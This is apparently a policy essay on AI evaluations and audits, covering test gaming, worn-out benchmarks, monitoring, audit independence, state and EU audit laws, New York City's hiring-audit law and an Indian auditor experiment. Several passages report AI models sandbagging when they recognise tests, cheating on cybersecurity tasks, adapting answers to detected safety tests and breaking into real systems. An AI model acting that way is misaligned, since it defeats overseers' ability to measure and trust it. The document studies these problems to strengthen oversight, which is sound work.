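Evaluation awareness is one more reason to distrust a model's failure on a test of ability, since the model may have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. It matters less when the model succeeds.

### Keeping companies from gaming the test

Companies can improve a score without improving the product much. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating on that side too. Several manufacturers had evidently strengthened the side that the testers hit.

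AI companies can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above their true level, on average.

NIST keeps its test photographs hidden, which makes it harder for face recognition companies to tailor their software to the test, and Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private for a similar reason. But a company might submit one version of its software and sell another. Crash testers usually avoid this problem by buying cars from dealers. A regulator could similarly test an AI model through an ordinary customer's account as well as through the access the developer provides. For the hiring tool, it could calculate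 selection rates from real applicants' records, which are harder to game than a special test.

The model may also cheat on the test on its own. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which investigators checked each run individually. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the tasks honestly only 26.1% of the time. If a law had required precautions for models scoring above 40%, the average model would have exceeded that threshold only because of cheating. Clear instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from another cybersecurity benchmark, so a regulator should ask how closely anyone checked the runs before accepting a low figure.

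### Tests that wear out

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

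A test that the best models always pass can't show which of them is more capable, or how fast they are improving. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, which makes them look almost equal. But on Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol always failed. An old test can still be useful for weaker models. For example, officials will want to know if a small model that anyone can download starts to beat Zero Energy.

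Replacing the questions can restore some of the information. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, but 39.0% on a version that used software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, or the model may have seen the older ones in training. Either way, a regulator who saw only the first score would have been misled about the model's ability to exploit new flaws.

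People can also dispute what should follow from the result of a worn-out test. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could run an influence campaign, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, but outsiders would have had good reason to be suspicious if the company had raised them only after a bad result in a test with legal consequences. A law should settle in advance who decides that a test has worn out and which precautions apply until there is a better one.

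Legislators also shouldn't write a particular benchmark into a statute. They could specify the property to be tested, such as the ability to attack a defended network, and let an agency replace the test. Crash testers can already replace their tests without new legislation. In 2021, when most cars were doing well in the original side-impact test, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced one with a heavier and faster barrier, and only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a good rating.

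### Monitoring and repeated tests

Defenders of testing can reply that nobody has to rely on a single pre-release test. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, calls such tests necessary but wants control to depend more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A developer might give a model to 100 trusted companies, study what it does there, and apply for permission to widen access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

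Field monitoring can catch what a laboratory test misses. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests, and it also monitors them during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The employer could monitor the hiring tool simply by recalculating selection rates after each recruitment round and investigating any sudden change.

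For frontier models, monitoring is a partial remedy. It may detect harm only after it has happened, and a developer can't recall a model whose weights are already public. Investigators can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company scanned about 141,000 records of tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It found three but missed a fourth, from January, until August. A later scan of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could become less effective as AI develops, so regulators can't assume monitoring will make up for weaker tests.

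### Which decisions current tests can support

A bad result on a current test can justify precautions. Zero Energy is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can attack some reasonably well-defended networks without human help. That is enough for a regulator to require strong safeguards and tight security for the model's weights, even though we can't predict from the result how many real companies would be breached. OpenAI used a similar rule when it treated GPT-6 Astra as potentially "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk, because it could not rule that level out. Missing safeguards could let an attacker shut down a hospital, which is worse than the expense and annoyance of unnecessary ones.

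Tests can also *disprove a specific claim*. If a developer advertises that nobody can bypass its safeguards, a single successful bypass disproves the claim. If a vendor states that its hiring tool passes men and women at equal rates, an official can check this against applicants' records without predicting anything. A public buyer can use NIST's results to reject inaccurate face recognition software, as long as it then tests the remaining candidates with its own cameras, population and threshold.

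AI tests can also support a requirement to test. In the Carnegie report on California's law, Singer and colleagues expect that many governments, before allowing a model's release, will want confidence that its developer has tested it properly. Inspectors can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, tried hard to elicit the model's abilities and reported the failures.

The evidence is much too weak to justify exempting a frontier model from precautions because it did well on tests. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, and a model may behave well in an alignment evaluation because it is responding to signs that it is being tested. A regulator also should not fine one company and spare another over a small difference in their models' cheating rates when both rates come from 25 scenarios and could change with the task.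 Certifying that a model is safe in general would require evidence about untested uses and future attackers.

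## What makes an audit independent

An outside auditor can stop a developer from reporting only its favorable test results, as long as the developer doesn't control what the auditor can see or publish.

### What an audit consists of

An audit has five parts: an object, criteria that the object should meet, evidence, a conclusion, and a reader who relies on the conclusion. Suppose an auditor examines the hiring tool. The object is the version of the software that scored applications between January and June. Her criterion might be the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Her evidence is the record of who applied and who passed. If 30% of men and 18% of women passed, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, so she concludes that the tool fails the criterion. Her reader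 might be the employer, a rejected applicant or a judge.

A developer that announces "we had our model audited for safety" has said what was audited but not which criteria were used, so nobody can tell what result would have counted as a failure.

An *evaluation* measures something and doesn't need a pass mark. In one evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a practice network on all 12 attempts. An auditor could use that result as evidence if the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with that ability. In a *red-team exercise*, attackers look for failures, and their report can't show that a system meets a standard. In an *inspection*, public officials examine something, and they can often use legal powers and arrive without notice. *Certification* is a formal decision, usually after tests or an audit, that something meets a standard. Its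 maker can then advertise the certification, often to people who won't read the standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, the safety mark of the testing company UL appears on 22 billion products a year.

In most industries, a company conducts a first-party audit of itself, a customer conducts a second-party audit of its supplier, and an auditor that is neither the company nor its customer conducts a third-party audit. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini instead used the AI Now Institute's narrower definition of "third-party", which excludes anyone under contract to the company, and called an audit by a hired contractor second-party. A firm that a developer pays to examine its safety practices is therefore a third party in ordinary commercial usage but a second party in theirs.

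Auditors can be called independent when they are not, so it is more useful to ask who selects them, who pays them, what they are allowed to see, who may publish their findings, and who checks their work.

### Selection, payment, publication and oversight

A company that selects its own auditor can look for a lenient one, which accountants call opinion shopping. It can also limit the audit's scope, for example to its best-behaved model. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would make both harder. A regulator could go further and assign the auditor, or draw one by lot from a list of qualified firms.

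An auditor paid by the company she audits is under pressure to please it even if her fee doesn't depend on the result, because she will want the next contract. In other fields, one common warning sign is a single client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, though a firm could also reduce each developer's share by auditing other kinds of companies.

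Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A regulator could also pay for them with a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such arrangements work, so they called for urgent research rather than recommending a particular arrangement.

Many people with the skills to audit a frontier developer have worked for one and still own shares in it, which they can't easily sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Recent employees could still work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, partly to keep them from becoming figureheads for subcontractors with conflicts of interest.

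An auditor can do little about a serious fault if her contract forbids her to mention it. When Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, developers and evaluators generally negotiated confidential contracts case by case. The researchers propose that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, should receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections and the auditor's replies would be recorded.

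Auditors also need supervision. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after a fraud. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether she reached the same conclusion. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended formal evaluation of auditors, and possibly accreditation.

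Several contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain business if audits became compulsory, which is a reason for caution about the paper's case for a large auditing industry. The concern is weaker for its proposed rules on conflicts of interest, because they would restrict these organisations.

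### What each kind of access can reveal

Auditors have *black-box access* if they can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. *White-box access* includes the model's weights, design and training data. *Grey-box access* is anything in between, such as seeing the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs.

With black-box access to the hiring tool, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that are identical except that one includes a career break, and see whether the break lowers the score. She would need the applicants' records to find out how many women the tool rejected, and she would have to talk to the recruiter to find out whether he ever looks past the scores. If the software is a simple statistical formula, she could also read its weights to see how much each part of an application counts.

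An auditor who can only send queries to a frontier model can prove that its safeguards fail by getting past them. But if the model refuses her requests, she needs a version without safeguards to find out what it can do. If she can read the model's written reasoning, she may find that it suspected a test or deliberately did badly. If she can train the model further, she can find out how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards. Access to the weights also lets her study the computation inside the model, though researchers can't yet reliably predict a frontier model's behavior from its weights alone.

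Even complete access to a model doesn't show whether the company followed its own rules before release. An auditor checking this needs records, such as release checklists and meeting minutes, and interviews with staff, who may describe a practice different from the written policy. Records of the company's computer use could expose a large training run that it had not disclosed.

Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. Wider access makes theft of the weights easier, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Auditors in other fields often protect secrets by working on the client's premises or showing sensitive documents to only part of the team. Evaluators can also run tests inside secure hardware that protects both the model and the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that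 were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. A level describes how strong the evidence is, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. The table gives the kind of favourable conclusion each level could support, with cost estimates that Brundage and colleagues describe as very uncertain.

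| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that are hard to elicit; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
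| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, extensive documents, interviews | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed systems; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access, all relevant records and staff | The company is very unlikely to have hidden a major training run or a significant safety gap | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with hardware or monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
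| 4: very high | Continuous; full access, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has a strong motive to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The most important difference between the two lower levels is how much the auditor must trust the company. At level 1, she accepts most of what the company tells her. At level 2, she repeats some of its tests, checks that customers are using the same model she examined, and relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself. In some fields, a level 1 review would not count as an audit. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits.

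Suppose a level 1 auditor reports that she queried a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A hospital would be wrong to read this as proof that the model can't help attackers. Financial auditors call this kind of misunderstanding the "expectations gap". The public often believes that an audit rules out fraud, when the auditor has promised much less. Publishing audit levels would help careful readers, but a developer could still advertise its model as "independently audited" without stating the level.

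Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 2 would be possible by mid-2026 and that, if large investments began soon, level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They designed level 4 partly for agreements between rival states, such as the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

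### Auditing a company or a system in use

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company that built it. A developer might guard its public chatbot well while its own staff use a more dangerous model with wide permissions. It might pass an audit and then relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool. It might also have strong safeguards against misuse by customers, which a thief could bypass by stealing poorly protected model weights.

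The ethics camp's audits usually start from a system in use and the people it affects, as in the complaints system that Raji and colleagues proposed. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended laws requiring companies to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them and to disclose the main findings of audits. They also wanted auditors to involve the people most likely to be harmed. A rejected applicant might point out a problem that an auditor with only a spreadsheet of scores could easily miss, such as software that can't read the layout produced by a screen reader for blind people.

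The company-wide audit would probably not cover the hiring tool, because Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only use or adapt other developers' models. They argue that when a developer fixes a problem, every product built on its model benefits. That argument holds for safeguards against cyberattacks but is weaker for bias in hiring, which may come from an employer's old performance ratings or the pass mark a recruiter sets. They accept that frontier audits need to be accompanied by checks on particular uses.

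Auditors with more independence tend to have less access. A researcher with no contract can choose what to audit and publish what she likes, but the company can refuse to show her its records and close her account. An auditor invited by the company sees much more, but has more to lose by offending it. Legislators can ease this trade-off by giving outsiders a right of access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give certain data to researchers approved by a national regulator.

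A safe harbour would help with testers' fear of retaliation. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and account closures if they disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. But Brundage and colleagues warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm within the scope of an audit.

### Illinois: a compulsory annual audit

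In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

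Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer selects the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest". Its audit clause doesn't explicitly limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, require a waiting period for staff who move between the two, or ban the auditor from selling the developer other services. A court might treat some of these ties as financial interests, but the legislators could have listed them in the act.

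The rules on access are stronger. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the act. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions could seriously handicap the auditor, who would find it hard to defend her conclusions without notes if the developer disputed them.

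The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed. The copy it sends to state officials is also redacted, so they can't routinely compare it with the full report to see whether the developer removed too much.

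The audit clause does not name a body to license auditors or review their work. Auditors must have relevant expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues point out that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI.

The audit criteria are the act's main weakness. The auditor checks compliance with a single section, which mostly requires a developer to write a safety framework, follow it and publish reports about its models. As in California, the developer chooses the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing and does not expressly require the auditor to test any model. The compulsory audit also does not cover the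 duty to report incidents, which is in another section.

The audit could still catch a developer that promised to test a model before release and then skipped the test. The act also provides civil penalties for violations but gives private citizens no right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

### California: rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

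The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave evidence on the California bills, describes their effects in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for the verification organisations. AB 1405 forbids anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit. On this account, California regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois requires developers to have an audit, but its audit clause does not require the auditor to be on any register. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of whether to license auditors.

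A register gives the state some control over who conducts audits, and it could exclude firms that sell favourable reports. But if officials applied the ban to journalists and academics who test a product without the company's consent, it would restrict the auditors who depend least on the industry, whose audits the ethics camp values most. That risk would disappear if the ban covered only paid work for clients.

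### The European Union: mostly self-assessment

The EU's AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Before putting it on the market, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For hiring software, the provider does this check itself, without an outside auditor, but must keep technical documents that regulators can demand. The procedure is therefore a first-party audit with legal consequences. New York City, by contrast, requires independent bias audits of some hiring tools.

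The act is stricter about some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied officially recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need approval from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require a notified body.

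Providers normally choose and pay their notified body, as in Illinois, but public authorities supervise it and can withdraw its status. The notified body may not offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. It can examine the training and test data. It can also examine the trained model if other reasonable methods have failed to settle whether the system complies. The public generally sees the declaration of conformity and a database entry, but has no right to read the full assessment.

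These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring software and most other stand-alone high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Frontier models don't go through a conformity assessment. Developers may sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which makes it easier to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must get independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models if they can find qualified evaluators. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

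### The ASSURE Act: evaluators assigned by the state

In December 2026 the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, which would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical incident or make a developer disclose information about it.

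The bill has not become law. It would differ greatly from the Illinois model because a developer could not replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. Evaluators inside the company could also follow decisions as staff made them, while an annual auditor has to reconstruct them from records. In this respect, they would resemble government inspectors more than hired auditors.

Anthropic's plan for evaluators inside the company, announced in September, may give them similar access, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Under the bill, the state would presumably decide whether to end the access.

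Bauer-Kahan's office does not specify in its summary who would pay the evaluators, which records and models they could examine, or whether they could publish their findings. Evaluators who reported only to the state could still help it enforce the law, but outsiders would have to trust officials to act on the findings. Long postings inside a company also risk capture. US bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and rotate the lead examiners partly for this reason.

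## Evidence on whether audits change behaviour

Most of these audit rules are too new for anyone to know whether they work. New York City has a longer record, because in July 2023 it became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The best evidence comes from outside AI, especially an experiment with factory auditors in India.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Every year, the employer must hire an independent auditor to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its *impact ratio*. The employer must publish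 a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The hiring tool's ratio for women, 0.6, fails the four-fifths rule, but the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating the law. Rejected applicants might still sue under other discrimination laws. The city was relying on publicity to make employers choose fairer software and to help applicants avoid unfair employers.

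Publicity can change employers' behaviour only if people can find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample recruit Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

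The 95% of employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may use one that the law doesn't cover, because the city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Other employers may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have kept a completed audit private, or may have posted it where the students didn't look. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

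One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law had therefore led the employer to avoid the tools there rather than make them fairer.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the same study, explains that lawyers may consider ignoring the law less risky than publishing evidence that could support a discrimination lawsuit. At the maximum daily fine, a year of non-compliance would cost $547,500, and a large lawsuit could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. This could mean that employers with worse results kept them private, or that most of the tools were fair.

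A later review, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This higher figure is compatible with the earlier result because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Many of the audits also left out applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know. Suppose that 30% of men pass the hiring tool, and that 27 of the 100 applicants known to be women pass. The women's impact ratio is then 0.9. But if another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, only 27 of 150 women passed and the ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the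 same mix of sex and race as the others.

Some audits provided almost no information about the tool. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor used randomly generated applicant scores. Such an audit would probably find equal treatment however biased the tool was.

The city did little to catch such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls reviewers made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department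 had not consulted the city's technology office, although its expertise was available.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has also gained money, staff and a research division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions a priority. The record so far is therefore mostly evidence about a compulsory audit with weak enforcement and no pass mark. It can't show whether hiring became less discriminatory, because nobody knows which employers use the tools or what their selection rates were before the law.

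### Pressure from outsiders

Researchers have had more visible success by naming companies in public. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Across 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, the software made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

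For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Original test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% |
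| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and each improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted. The publicity very likely contributed to this.

But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak evidence of how much the audit mattered. Nobody had tested those two companies on the photographs before, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. The comparison covered only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. This kind of software was also improving across the industry, and darker-skinned women were the group with the most room for improvement. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs were in the test, so they could have improved more on the test than in ordinary use.

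Outsiders can also check whether a company has published what it promised, without access to its systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times by not following its own safety framework. The framework, published in May, commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assigning it one of three tiers for each. The published safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers.

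OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said an older document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its safety work, and that the new framework explained how this work fits specific legal requirements. OpenAI had published assessments of the models under the older framework, but the Midas Project says it has no assessment for loss of control.

Readers of the safety reports can see that the tiers are missing, but they can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them privately or whether its published assessments were sound. A court might have to decide whether the law requires OpenAI to publish the tiers. Still, a missing document is stronger evidence of non-compliance here than in New York, where an employer with no posted audit may not be covered by Local Law 144. OpenAI published its framework because it is covered by the law at issue here.

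### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that an auditor's incentives affect both her report and the conduct of the company she audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid their auditors, as developers do under the Illinois act, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

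Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than the cost of measuring the pollution properly.
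- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the experiment, the researchers also rechecked plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 7% of readings for soot and other particles exceeded the legal limit, but in the rechecks 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

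The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. The estimated reduction is somewhat fragile. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most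 extreme readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence on the bonus for accuracy. Auditors under the new system reported much more pollution when the bonus began, but other things might have changed at the same time.

### The auditor's choice in numbers

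A simple model shows why the reforms may need one another. Suppose an auditor finds that a plant is over the limit. If she lies, she saves the cost of proper measurement, *s*, and keeps a client who might otherwise leave. If she is honest, the client leaves with probability *d*, and she loses future profits of *V*. If she lies, she faces a probability *q* of being caught and punished, which would cost her *K*. She gains from lying if:

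s + dV > qK

Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, so *s* is 26 in thousands of rupees. The other numbers are invented. If *d* is 80% and *V* is 25, honesty costs the auditor 20 in lost business on average. If *q* is 1% and *K* is 300, the expected penalty is 3. The table adds one reform at a time.

| Arrangement | Saved by not measuring | Expected loss of business if honest | Expected cost of punishment or lower pay | Net gain from lying |
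|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 26 | 20 | 3 | 43 |
| Add random assignment | 26 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| Add a higher fee from a central fund | 26 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Add rechecks | 26 | 0 | 40 | −14 |
| Add pay for accuracy | 26 | 0 | 57.5 | −31.5 |

Random assignment removes the auditor's fear of losing the client, because the plant can no longer dismiss her. The higher fee hardly changes the comparison, since she receives it whether or not she lies, but it makes her certificate more valuable (the table assumes that *K* rises to 400). It also lets her afford to do honest work. If a proper audit costs 40, she loses 16 at the old fee of 24 and earns 5 at the new fee of 45. Rechecks cover a fifth of readings, and if half of the lies they expose lead to punishment, *q* rises to 10%. If pay depends on accuracy, a habitual liar could fall from the top rate to the bottom one and lose 17.5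 per audit.

Rechecks seem to be the most important reform, but they would fail on their own. If the plant still chose the auditor and paid the old fee, the auditor would gain 46 from lying and expect to lose 30. Random assignment and rechecks without the higher fee would make honesty slightly better for the auditor than lying, but an honest auditor would lose money and have reason to leave the business.

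The model leaves out bribes. Under all four reforms, a plant would have to offer the auditor more than 31,500 rupees to lie, and a plant that feared closure might well pay that. This may be one reason why some false reports continued.

### Why a bounty for faults can fail

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) shows how paying auditors for each fault they find can go wrong. It uses evolutionary game theory, which models how people copy successful strategies.

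The model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Each auditor can either pay 1 unit for good methods, which catch 60% of unsafe companies, or pay nothing and catch none. The government can't tell which auditors have paid for good methods, but the companies can, and many learn to behave safely only when they face an auditor who has.

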